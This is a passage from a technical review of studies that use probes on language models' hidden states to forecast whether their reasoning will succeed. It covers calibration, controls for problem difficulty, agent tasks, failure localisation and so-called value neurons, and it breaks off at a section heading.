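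One of the paper's tables lists an AUROC of 0.67 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on KnowLogic, a set of logic questions, so the paper's claim that the AUROC was above 0.7 in every setting is slightly too strong. Scores were higher on mathematics. The best was above 0.9, for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, but that test had only 104 chunks from 25 problems. Chunks from the same problem are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 104.

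Zhang and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups forecasts of similar size, finds the gap between the average forecast and the observed success rate in each group, and averages the gaps. Suppose a probe gives 100 answers a 90% chance of being right and 80 are right, and gives another 100 a 40% chance and 45 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the error is 0.075. The probes' errors were below 0.10 in 18 of the 24 settings, and the largest was 0.14.

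A well-calibrated probe can still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B had a calibration error of only 0.03, but at the usual cut-off it classified almost every answer as correct. Its accuracy was 83%, about the same as if it had labelled every answer correct. On MATH and AIME, QwQ-32B's probes separated right from wrong answers much better.

Probes trained on mathematics transferred poorly to logic. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.80 on MATH, close to the 0.84 of a probe trained on MATH itself, but only 0.56 on logic. A probe trained on MATH reached 0.63 on logic. This is partly because success on logic was hard to predict even for a probe trained on it, which scored only 0.67. MATH-trained probes for the three largest models did better on logic, at 0.72 to 0.76. However, QwQ-32B's MATH probe fell to 0.55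 on GSM8K, another mathematics dataset. Calibration also suffered, with Llama-8B probes trained on other datasets having calibration errors of 0.25 to 0.31 on AIME. A stopping threshold chosen on one kind of problem may therefore correspond to a quite different chance of success on another.

### Reading the chunk before its answer

Those results concern checking, because each chunk already contains its answer. To test forecasting, Zhang and colleagues took hidden states from R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH at the ends of earlier paragraphs and labelled each one by whether the next intermediate answer was right. Prediction accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway, 74% at the 95% mark and 79% at the end. Nearly all the improvement came in the first and last tenths.

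These accuracies are less impressive given that roughly 70% of the test answers were right, as the paper's precision and recall for this model on MATH imply. Always predicting success would therefore have been more accurate than the probe at the 10% mark and equally accurate halfway. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, because its training loss gave more weight to the rarer wrong answers, trading some accuracy for a better chance of catching them. The paper's AUROC curve, which does not have this problem, also rises towards the end of the chunk.

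The late rise may only show that the model is about to write its answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained a probe to pick out a model's final answer from several candidates in a synthetic reasoning task. The probe's accuracy was at chance (18%) sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, then rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. When the model was about to mention a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate with 97% accuracy but could barely identify the final answer. In a different model and task, however, Han and colleagues could identify the final answer more easily than the candidate the model was about to mention.

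### Forecasting a complete solution

Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, tried to predict whether a whole step-by-step solution would succeed. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two general-purpose models that write short solutions, on algebra questions (AQuA), Chinese school mathematics (cn-k12) and olympiad problems. For each pairing of model and dataset, they trained a small neural network on the model's hidden states from 10,000 solutions and tested it on 1,000, half of them correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They compared it with a BERT-based text classifier, which was given the same text but not the hidden states.

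The table shows accuracy in percent at different points in the solution.

| Model and dataset | Probe, prompt only | Probe, 10% | Probe, 50% | Probe, 90% | Probe, complete | Text, prompt only | Text, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 60.0 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 53.5 | 50.6 |
| Llama, olympiad | 76.4 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 69.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama, cn-k12 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 62.4 |
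| Mistral, AQuA | 64.7 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 60.1 | 71.8 |
| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8 | 71.7 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Mistral, cn-k12 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 68.5 |

The probe's predictions were little better halfway through a solution than from the prompt alone. The largest gain by that point was 2.4 points, and with 1,000 test solutions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The prompt-only figures may also be slightly too high, since Afzal and colleagues apparently chose the best layer by its accuracy on the test set. Because the models always picked the most probable token, the prompt already determined the outcome, and the later text could only make that outcome easier to detect.

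The largest late gain came on AQuA with Mistral, from 67.4% to 80.2% over the last tenth of the solution. By then the probe had access to the answer and any remarks about it. Mistral's failed solutions often stated that none of the options fitted. The text classifier could use such remarks too, and it did slightly better than the probe between the 60% and 90% marks.

Afzal and colleagues also interrupted Llama partway through 100 solutions per dataset and asked for an immediate answer. Halfway through its solutions to the olympiad problems, its answer matched the one in its full solution only 28 times out of 100, although the probe could forecast success there with 76.5% accuracy. This suggests that the probe was not just checking an answer the model already had. However, the interruption itself was disruptive, since the answers matched only 57 times even with 99% of the solution written.

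The models could write at most 512 tokens, and Llama's olympiad solutions averaged 402. Some failures were probably unfinished solutions, so the probe may partly have been predicting length.

### The first few tokens

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) read the model's hidden states at the start of the reasoning instead. The main model was Qwen3-8B, which learned by imitating larger Qwen3 models (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). David gave it 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH. The probe averaged the last layer's hidden states over the four most recent tokens, compressed the result to at most 128 numbers, and applied a linear classifier.

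After four tokens of reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.84. At eight tokens, a predictor that combined the length of the text with the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.59, more than 0.21 below the probe. The probe's score declined at later positions. David attributes the decline to the easy problems having finished by then, which left only hard ones to compare.

Four tokens can contain hardly any mathematics, so the signal must come mostly from the question. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, a prediction based only on a problem's group would have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so it detected more than whether a problem was easy or hard, but it could have been detecting finer differences in difficulty.

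David also limited every answer to 512 tokens, and Qwen3-8B was still reasoning at that point in 566 of the 1,500 attempts. If these unfinished attempts were counted as wrong, they would make up most of the roughly 620 failures implied by the solve rates. The probe would then mostly be predicting whether the model would finish within 512 tokens, rather than whether its reasoning would be correct.

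Kirin designed a test to separate forecasting from checking, using 599 new logic questions. It covered only solutions that stated no answer in their first 48 tokens, identified by a software search for phrases such as "the answer is". The probe read the hidden states over the prompt and those tokens and predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model had given to its own tokens. This is better evidence of forecasting than David's result, and it comes from a model trained with reinforcement learning. However, the test set was small, with 45 wrong answers among 412.

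The information was also available in the text. DeBERTa, a text classifier that Kirin trained on the same prompts and tokens, scored 0.770. On a second set of 1,164 questions, simple facts about the question combined with token probabilities predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe still scored the right one higher 74% of the time. It did so mainly in pairs where the wrong attempt reached its answer sooner, so it may have been detecting early answers.

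### Stopping when the probe is confident

Zhang and colleagues used their probe to stop reasoning early. Their rule checks the intermediate answers in order and returns the first one whose probe score exceeds a threshold. If the scores are 0.40, 0.70, 0.91 and 0.95 and the threshold is 0.85, the rule returns the third answer and skips the rest of the reasoning.

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, a threshold of 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens. Accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full reasoning, a difference of about two questions on the 500-question test. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. The probe also did better than stopping after a fixed number of answers. At similar token use, the probe reached 87.4% accuracy with a threshold of 0.8, while the fixed rule reached about 82.5%.

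A stopping rule can save this much without estimating success, because it only needs to detect that the answer will not change. If a model has settled on a wrong answer, stopping is no worse than letting it finish. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect when a model's final answer had first appeared, whether or not it was correct. Stopping at that point cut reasoning by 14 to 55% on average across four datasets.

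Models often keep reasoning long after they settle on an answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, repeatedly interrupted Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice, numerical, search and tool-selection tasks. Its answer changed in only 32% of queries, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, excluded problems that the models could answer without reasoning. Even on the remaining problems, a Gemma 4 model typically settled after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68%.

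The text after that point often looks like careful checking but has little effect on the answer. On AIME problems, Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers that GPT-OSS-20B had written after settling on an answer, and the model kept its answer 95% of the time. It kept its answer 61% of the time when they altered a fifth of the numbers in the earlier reasoning.

Testing a probe on attempts where the model has settled on a wrong answer would show whether the probe predicts success or only detects that the model has settled. These attempts should score low if it predicts success and high if it detects settling. Only a probe that predicts success could help a developer decide to discard such an attempt and start again.

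## Do the probes read the attempt or only the difficulty of the problem?

A probe can do well on most of the tests described so far without detecting anything about the attempt it is scoring. Some problems are much harder than others for a given model, and its hidden states still contain information about the problem while it writes the solution. A probe that recognises hard problems will therefore give low scores to most of the attempts that fail. David's probe may well be doing this, since it had an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning.

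### Splitting the AUROC

When researchers pool attempts at many problems, some of the pairs that an AUROC compares come from a single problem and the rest from two different ones. Yigit Utku Bulut's *It's the Problem, Not the Path* separates the two kinds:

AUROC_pooled = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between,

where λ is the share of pairs that come from a single problem. The formula only involves counting: the share of pairs ranked correctly overall is a weighted average of the shares in the two groups. A predictor that knows only the problem gives every attempt at it the same score. All its same-problem pairs are ties, and its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5.

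Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. (An agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools and reacting to the results.) It solved the easy task nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the easy task a score of 0.9 and every attempt at the hard task 0.1. The ten correct and ten incorrect attempts form 100 pairs:

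| Correct attempt | Incorrect attempt | Pairs | Credit for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Hard task | Hard task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| All pairs | | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, although the predictor is no better than a coin toss at telling which attempt at either task succeeded.

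Here λ is 18%, but it shrinks quickly as the number of problems grows. With fifty problems of each kind, only 900 of the 250,000 pairs (0.36%) would consist of two attempts at the same problem, and the predictor would still score 0.90. With one attempt per problem, as in David's experiment, there are no such pairs.

A small λ doesn't show that a probe measures only difficulty. A probe that could predict how each attempt would end would also rank attempts at different problems correctly, so researchers can't use the pooled score to distinguish it from a probe that measures only difficulty. They can instead check whether predictions from the hidden states are more accurate than predictions from the question alone, or sample many attempts at each problem and compare attempts at the same problem.

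### How far difficulty alone can go

To find out how well a score based only on a problem's difficulty could predict correctness, Bulut took 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 problems. Bulut scored each solution by the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem, without using the solution itself. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was whether that attempt was right. The score had an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut found in papers on probes. On GPQA-Diamond, with 256 attempts per question by Llama-3.3-70B, the same method had an AUROC of 0.917. The method can't be used on a new problem because it needs graded attempts.

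Bulut then reconstructed David's experiment with a different model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using a public set of its solutions to 128 MATH problems, with 256 solutions to each. The pooled scores below come from eight attempts at each problem. The within-problem scores come from all the attempts at the 22 problems with a reasonable mix of successes and failures. These 22 problems account for 94% of the failures in the set.

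| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527) |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 (0.461 to 0.502) |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 (0.467 to 0.526) |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 (0.494 to 0.555) |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 (0.491 to 0.542) |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 (0.468 to 0.526) |

The reconstruction reproduces David's pooled result almost exactly, but the result disappears when attempts are compared only with others at the same problem. The pooled score also drops sharply within the first 16 tokens. David had attributed a decline at later positions to easy problems finishing early, but that can't explain this drop, because no attempt in the reconstruction finished before 128 tokens. Bulut's explanation is that the hidden states at the first few tokens still carry information about the prompt, and that this information fades as the model writes.

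A probe trained on pooled attempts might miss differences within a problem because difficulty is easier to learn. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on the remainder. It scored 0.490 at four tokens, 0.556 at 32 and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Separate probes for each of the 22 problems did well at four tokens on only three, with AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. Those three problems contain 84 of the 2,178 failures. In the first two, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. The third result is less certain, because the best of the 22 probes reached as high as 0.76 by chance when Bulut shuffled the labels.

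### Difficulty as a value estimate

Difficulty is relevant to the search for a value function, since a probe that correctly reads the model's success rate on a problem has read the value function at the start of the attempt. Such a probe must score 0.5 within problems, because all attempts at a problem start from the same state. The within-problem control doesn't affect the finding by Lugoloobi and colleagues that prompt probes usually predict success better than the question's wording does, but it undermines the claim that a probe a few tokens into an attempt detects anything about how that attempt is going.

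The first four tokens may also contain very little information about whether an attempt will succeed. Suppose half of a model's four-token openings to a problem lead to success 55% of the time, and the other half 45%. A perfect predictor that sees only the opening would then have a within-problem AUROC of 0.55. The real gap between openings could be smaller. Bulut reused existing solutions and sampled no continuations from these openings, so the highest achievable AUROC is unknown. A score of 0.496 could therefore mean that the probe missed a small difference or that there was none.

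In another experiment, Bulut sampled continuations to test whether partial solutions contain sudden breakthroughs. The experiment covered 89 MATH problems with each of two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, for 178 cases. Bulut cut one solution per case at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and sampled four continuations from each cut, each with up to 1,024 more tokens of reasoning. If success suddenly becomes likely after some point, the model may have had a crucial idea there, or the remaining work may now just fit into 1,024 tokens.

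To separate the two, Bulut gave fresh attempts the same total budget. For example, continuations from a cut at 3,072 tokens were compared with new attempts of 4,096 tokens. A case counted if at least three of the four continuations succeeded, the success rate stayed high at the next cut, and it was at least 50 percentage points above that of the fresh attempts. Three cases passed, but in two of them a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens also usually solved the problem, which leaves one of 178.

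That threshold is demanding, and partial solutions did help. In all nine cases where the continuations had done well at the last cut and an exact comparison was possible, continuing beat starting again, by a median of 31 points. But in 11 of the 13 cases of this kind, including some without an exact match, fresh attempts also reached the 75% mark with a large enough token budget, so the earlier reasoning had mostly saved tokens. A value function measured under a token limit therefore partly reflects whether the model will finish in time, which was also a problem with David's 512-token limit.

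Bulut's results come from two small models run in compressed 4-bit form, and the within-problem test covers only mathematics. A preregistered test on the same models was inconclusive. A predictor based on the question had an AUROC of 0.83, and adding fifteen summary measures of the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. The interval for the change runs from −0.05 to +0.17, so a moderate benefit is possible.

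Zhang and colleagues probed positions where the model has just stated an intermediate answer, so a null result at arbitrary early tokens doesn't apply to their probes. Bulut predicts that the same controls would considerably lower those probes' scores, but has not tested this. The data needed for the test exist, because a single solution often contains both right and wrong intermediate answers.

### Two answers to the same question

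Kirin sampled four answers to every logic question, so the within-problem test can be run on Ouro-RLTT, the looped model described earlier. The probe on that model scored 0.758 on the first 48 tokens, compared with 0.515 for token confidence (the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens). But token confidence is a poor measure of difficulty. The number of reasoning steps a question requires and the length of the prompt alone gave a score of 0.686.

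For the second set, of 1,164 harder questions, Kirin therefore gave the comparison predictor six facts about each question:

| Predictor on the second set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The hidden states add 0.153 over token confidence alone. They add 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109, when the baseline also includes the question features. The second comparison is strict because one of the six question features is the correct option (true, false or unknown), which would not be available to a real predictor.

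Kirin reports that the hidden states already contain information about the correct option after 48 tokens, even in attempts that go wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kirin trained a probe to predict which option the model would choose. For 155 answers that turned out wrong, the probe predicted the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17% of the time. In this case the probe was evidently picking up something about the question rather than the course of the attempt.

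Comparing two answers to the same question controls for all of these features at once. The probe's 74% score, mentioned earlier, comes from 73 such pairs across 43 questions and has an interval of 64 to 83%. The predictor based on token confidence and question features scored 52%. This is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect something about an individual attempt before the answer is stated.

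The probe seems to detect haste. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the second set, the wrong answer came earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. The haste is also visible in the text. A simple classifier based on words and character sequences in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, and the fine-tuned text classifier DeBERTa ranked 72% correctly. The signal passes Bulut's control, but an estimate that tracked the quality of the reasoning should also distinguish right from wrong attempts that take equally long.

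It is unclear whether the result holds elsewhere. On GSM8K, Ouro-RLTT gets about 95% of its answers right, which leaves few mixed pairs even among 2,000 problems. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly (interval 45 to 61%). For Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the model from which Ouro-RLTT was trained by further reinforcement learning, the figure was 57% (interval 46 to 67%). That test read only the first 32 tokens, and in most of the answers that Kirin inspected, the reasoning had not started by then.

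Kirin also trained probes to rank finished candidate answers from public datasets by quality. At an early layer of Ouro-RLTT, the probe picked one of the best candidates 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, where chance is 28%. But in a small test on 16 questions, such probes predicted which of the model's own answers were correct with an AUROC between 0.35 and 0.48, so judging the quality of a text is evidently a different task from forecasting the model's own success.

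Some uses of the correctness probes worked. When the model declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest probe scores, its accuracy on the rest was 92.6%, compared with 88.4% when length and token confidence were used to select the questions. That probe was applied to the reasoning up to the final line, which often already contained the conclusion. Using a probe to choose among four finished answers gave a correct one for 34 of 39 questions, compared with 23 expected from random choice and 35 from a selector based only on length and format.

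None of Kirin's attempts to improve the generation itself succeeded:

- Steering the hidden states, with directions chosen in seven different ways, produced no consistent change in accuracy.
- Letting a probe decide which questions should receive more loops was no better than assigning the same loops at random.
- Branching from slightly altered hidden states found a correct answer in 61% of cases, compared with 75% for ordinary sampling, though on only four tasks.
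- Training a small add-on to the model, so that a chosen direction would accompany correct answers, raised accuracy by 0.8 points when Kirin then added that direction, with an interval from −3.6 to 5.0.

The steering directions came from older probes, not the one that reads the first 48 tokens, so these failures provide little evidence about whether the model uses the early signal.

### Long tasks with tools

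Agents offer a better chance of finding differences between attempts, because more can go wrong during a long task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied collections of repeated attempts by the same agent at the same tasks, mostly in software engineering. In 80,036 attempts by three Llama-3 models, a score based only on how often each model failed each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Pairs of attempts at the same task made up less than 0.07% of all pairs in the main collections for which the researchers calculated the share, and at most 0.16% in a separate benchmark without coding tasks.

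The hidden-state tests used two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each model attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. Linear probes took as input the hidden state at the last token of the model's first, third, fifth and tenth turns, at four layers. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. One Qwen probe reached 0.551, the only result that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For Laguna, the data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not one of around 0.53.

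The hidden states contained a lot of information about the length of the text so far and about which software project the task came from. For Laguna, a predictor that used three simple measures of length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at each turn, by 0.03 to 0.09, but its AUROC within tasks was 0.50, which is chance.

The team also found a flaw in tests that read an attempt at a fixed percentage of its length. Nobody knows where the 25% mark is until the attempt is over, so its position reveals the final length. A published monitor that they rebuilt had an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark, but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered a similar amount of work. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.61. Afzal and colleagues also read their solutions at fixed percentages, so their tests have the same flaw.

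Visible behaviour predicts success better later in an attempt. For the Llama-3 models, predictors based on signs such as error messages and repetition had a within-task AUROC of 0.509 after one turn and 0.598 after ten, measured on the same 63,657 attempts. In a comparison of 17 models, weaker agents were also easier to predict, with a within-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Perhaps weak agents fail in more obvious ways, but the models differed in many other respects.

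Even a within-task AUROC of 0.60 is well short of what a developer would need to abandon attempts early. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded attempts under a fixed token budget, using artificial monitors of known quality that judged each attempt after five turns. For Laguna, stopping attempts early increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million.

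Knowing which tasks were hard was far more useful. With two million tokens, Qwen solved 162 tasks when they were chosen using another model's success rates, compared with 53 when it worked through them in turn. The replay assumed that the average number of tokens needed for each task was known in advance, which makes the method look better than it is.

### Finding the step where reasoning goes wrong

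A model can give a wrong answer because it could never solve the problem or because it made a mistake in an attempt that had been going well. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used rollouts to distinguish these cases. They collected 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems from each of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and divided every attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens. For the incorrect attempts, they estimated the chance of success at about every second step by sampling 8 or 16 continuations.

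Low estimates can be misleading when they rest on so few samples, so the researchers looked at the highest value at the current step or any later one:

V*_t = max V_t′ over all t′ ≥ t.

An attempt counted as unrecoverable once V* had fallen to 0.1 or less. Suppose the values from the prompt onwards are 6/8, 5/8, 0/8, 2/8, 0/8 and 0/8. No continuation succeeds from the third position, but two of the eight succeed from the fourth, so the attempt could still be saved. V* falls to zero only at the fifth position, so the attempt was lost in the step that ends there.

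This gives three kinds of failure. In a capability gap, V* is at or below 0.1 from the start. In a near miss, V* stays above 0.1 throughout, but the final answer is wrong. In a derailed attempt (the paper's term is "PIT"), V* starts above 0.1 and falls below it before the end. Slightly more than half of the failures at both model sizes were capability gaps.

Subhnil and colleagues then trained a small transformer on the sequence of hidden states to predict whether the answer was right. At the end of the attempt, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The hidden states improved on the text features, but by less than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful improvement.

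For the 8B model, the probe gave at least a 50% chance of being right to 80% of the capability gaps and 81% of the derailed attempts, but only 47% of the near misses. If it had measured only difficulty, it should have given the capability gaps the lowest scores, since the model had almost no chance on those problems. The rates are high partly because more than 80% of all attempts were correct, so even a calibrated forecast seldom falls below 50%. A second probe, trained partly on the sampled success rates, gave near misses higher scores than derailed attempts, the opposite order. The two probes read the same hidden states, though their training also differed in other ways, so what a probe appears to detect depends heavily on how researchers train it.

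Locating the step where an attempt goes wrong was harder. Failed attempts usually go wrong late, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through. For the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step came within two steps of it in 46.3% of 2,289 attempts, compared with 46.9% for the rule. The rule was more accurate in all ten training runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points with one version of the training loss, but did not clearly beat it with the other. For the 8B model, the only probe they tried scored 43%, compared with 50% for the rule.

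That probe was trained to predict the sampled success rates themselves, and its average absolute error was larger than that from always predicting zero. This is weaker evidence against the probe than it seems, because its training loss favours predicting the mean, while the median minimises average absolute error. For example, if nine values in ten are 0 and the tenth is 1, always predicting the true mean of 0.1 gives an average absolute error of 0.18, compared with 0.10 for always predicting 0.

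The failure to find the step is also weaker evidence than it appears. Because of how the researchers stored the hidden states, the reading for the final step came from an earlier step in about half of the attempts. The labels are noisy too, because they depend on a few continuations at every second step. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that this noise matters more than the storage problem.

### Coherence or correctness?

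A probe that rates derailed attempts highly may be responding to how well each step follows from the last. Reasoning can stay consistent even after it has settled on a wrong approach. In *PAIR*, Kim, In and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had GPT-4o-mini insert an error, such as a faulty inference or the wrong tool, into one earlier turn in records of multi-turn tasks. They left the turn that the probe had to judge unchanged. Probes on hidden states became much less accurate. Probes that used simple statistics of the agent's attention, such as how much of it went to earlier turns, lost less accuracy.

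A second test compared turns that fitted the conversation well but were wrong with turns that took the right action but contradicted an earlier error. All three hidden-state probes scored at or below chance, meaning they tended to rate the wrong turns higher. The attention probe scored well above chance.

The result is a serious reason for caution about using such probes on flawed reasoning, but the design allows other explanations. Kim and colleagues changed one turn and kept everything after it, including the tools' responses, so the altered records contain inconsistencies that a real agent's would not. The paper also gives two conflicting descriptions of the second test. In the main text, both right and wrong turns follow a corrupted history, but in the appendix only the right turns do, and the wrong ones follow a clean history. If the appendix is accurate, a probe that simply gave lower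 scores after a corrupted history would also fall below chance.

Kim and colleagues labelled each turn by whether it was the right thing to do next, while a value function gives the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. An agent that has just corrected a serious error may still be less likely to finish the task than one that has wasted a turn on a task that was going well. In that case, a forecast of success should rank the correction below the wasted turn. Sampling continuations after both kinds of turn would show whether the hidden-state probes had ranked them in the wrong order.

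## Do particular neurons carry the estimate?

Most of the probes described so far read a whole hidden state, so even an accurate one reveals little about where in the state the information is. Xu and colleagues report that less than 1% of a hidden state's entries are enough to predict success, and that setting those entries to zero ruins a model's performance on math. Taken at face value, the two results would mean that a small, identifiable set of entries carries a success estimate that the model depends on.

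Xu and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the hidden state. The word more often refers to a unit inside a layer that computes its own output. A coordinate of the hidden state is more like a running total that every earlier layer can add to.

### Finding the value neurons

The value probe is a small neural network with 1,024 inner units. Xu and colleagues trained it by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which minimises the sum of the squared TD errors along each solution. This pulls neighbouring predictions together and moves the last one towards the reward. For example, if the probe predicts 0.5 before the answer begins, then 0.6 and 0.8 at two later points, and the answer is right (a reward of 1), the TD errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09.

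Xu and colleagues prefer this method because a probe fitted directly to the final reward could rely on fixed features of the question. However, their main test uses only the prediction at the end of the prompt, so it can't distinguish a success estimate from a measure of difficulty.

To find the important coordinates, Xu and colleagues added up the absolute values of the weights connecting each one to the probe's inner units. They then removed the coordinates with the smallest totals, in stages, until only 1% remained. The AUROC stayed roughly level throughout. Qwen-2.5-7B has 3,584 coordinates per layer, so 1% is about 36. They call the remaining coordinates "value neurons". They found the same pattern in Llama and Phi models, and on science questions, programming and instruction-following.

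Value neurons predict success only modestly well. Their AUROC averaged 0.67 across four models and two datasets, compared with 0.60 for the correctness direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues and 0.62 for question length. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better than value neurons on both datasets (0.77 versus 0.71 on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and 0.65 versus 0.63 on the science questions). The value-neuron scores are for the best pruning ratio, so they are slightly too high if the researchers chose that ratio on the test data.

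A flat AUROC curve could mean either that the information is concentrated in those 36 coordinates or that it is spread so widely that many other sets of 36 would work as well. Training new probes on randomly chosen sets of 36 would distinguish the two, but Xu and colleagues report no such comparison. They argue that few coordinates could suffice because a single number can summarise everything a hidden state contains about a yes-or-no outcome. That is correct, but the number could be a weighted sum of all 3,584 coordinates. They present this argument, and a link between policies and values in idealised reinforcement learning, as motivation rather than proof.

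Stability across related models is better evidence that particular coordinates carry the estimate. Xu and colleagues trained separate value probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and on two models that other teams had made from it by RLVR. They measured overlap between two sets of value neurons as the number of coordinates in both sets divided by the number in at least one. With 1% of coordinates in each set, the original model's overlap with the two trained models was 0.28 and 0.29, or about 16 shared coordinates out of 36. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the selection is not arbitrary. But related models would also share any coordinates that stand out for other reasons, such as unusually large values.

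### Neurons that respond to surprises

Xu and colleagues also looked for what they call dopamine neurons, coordinates that track changes in the chance of success. They split each solution into paragraphs and estimated each paragraph's TD error by sampling continuations, as in the geometry example.

The researchers rescaled each coordinate using its average and spread over the whole solution, then averaged the rescaled values over each paragraph. They trained a probe with 32 hidden units to predict the TD error from these averages. When they pruned the probe in the same way as before, a small share of the coordinates again predicted the error about as well as all of them.

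They trained and tested this probe only on paragraphs where the estimated value had changed by more than 0.3. This threshold removes many changes that are only sampling noise, but also the ordinary steps that would make up most of a monitor's input. On the 7B model, the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured TD errors, averaged over all layers, was 0.28, compared with 0.15 at a threshold of 0.1, 0.27 at 0.2 and 0.19 at 0.4. If large gains and large losses were equally common, a predictor that could only tell one from the other would have to be right about two times in three to reach a correlation of 0.28.

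The threshold can also make problem difficulty a confound again. A change larger than 0.3 must be a fall if the model starts with a 90% chance of success, and a rise if it starts at 10%. A predictor given only the problem's difficulty can therefore often guess the direction. Rescaling within each solution should weaken this effect, since it removes anything that stays constant throughout the solution. A comparison predictor given only the value before each paragraph would show how much of the effect remains.

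The paper's illustrations follow coordinate 1,517 in layer 5. In one solution to a problem the model was likely to fail, the coordinate's activation peaks when the model finds a critical logical step and again when it derives the key result. In a solution that began well and then failed, its activation drops where the model makes its mistake. The coordinate also ranked among the dopamine neurons on a second mathematics dataset, where the paper shows another peak and another trough. A few selected solutions can't show how reliably the coordinate behaves this way.

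The dopamine probe was more convincing as a guide for search. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidates and continued from the one with the highest probe score. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when choosing among the four at random and 67.3% when asking the model for the probability that each candidate was correct. The gain varied by model, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 54.6%, hardly better than the 54.2% from a majority vote over complete answers.

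The probe was also trained on MATH500 problems, and Xu and colleagues don't make clear whether the search test excluded them. On GSM8K, which avoids this concern, the Llama probe trained on MATH500 raised accuracy from 90.7% to 94.4%. This is good evidence that the probe picks up something useful about individual steps, but weaker evidence about particular neurons, because the search used the prediction of a whole probe from the best layer.

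### Removing the neurons

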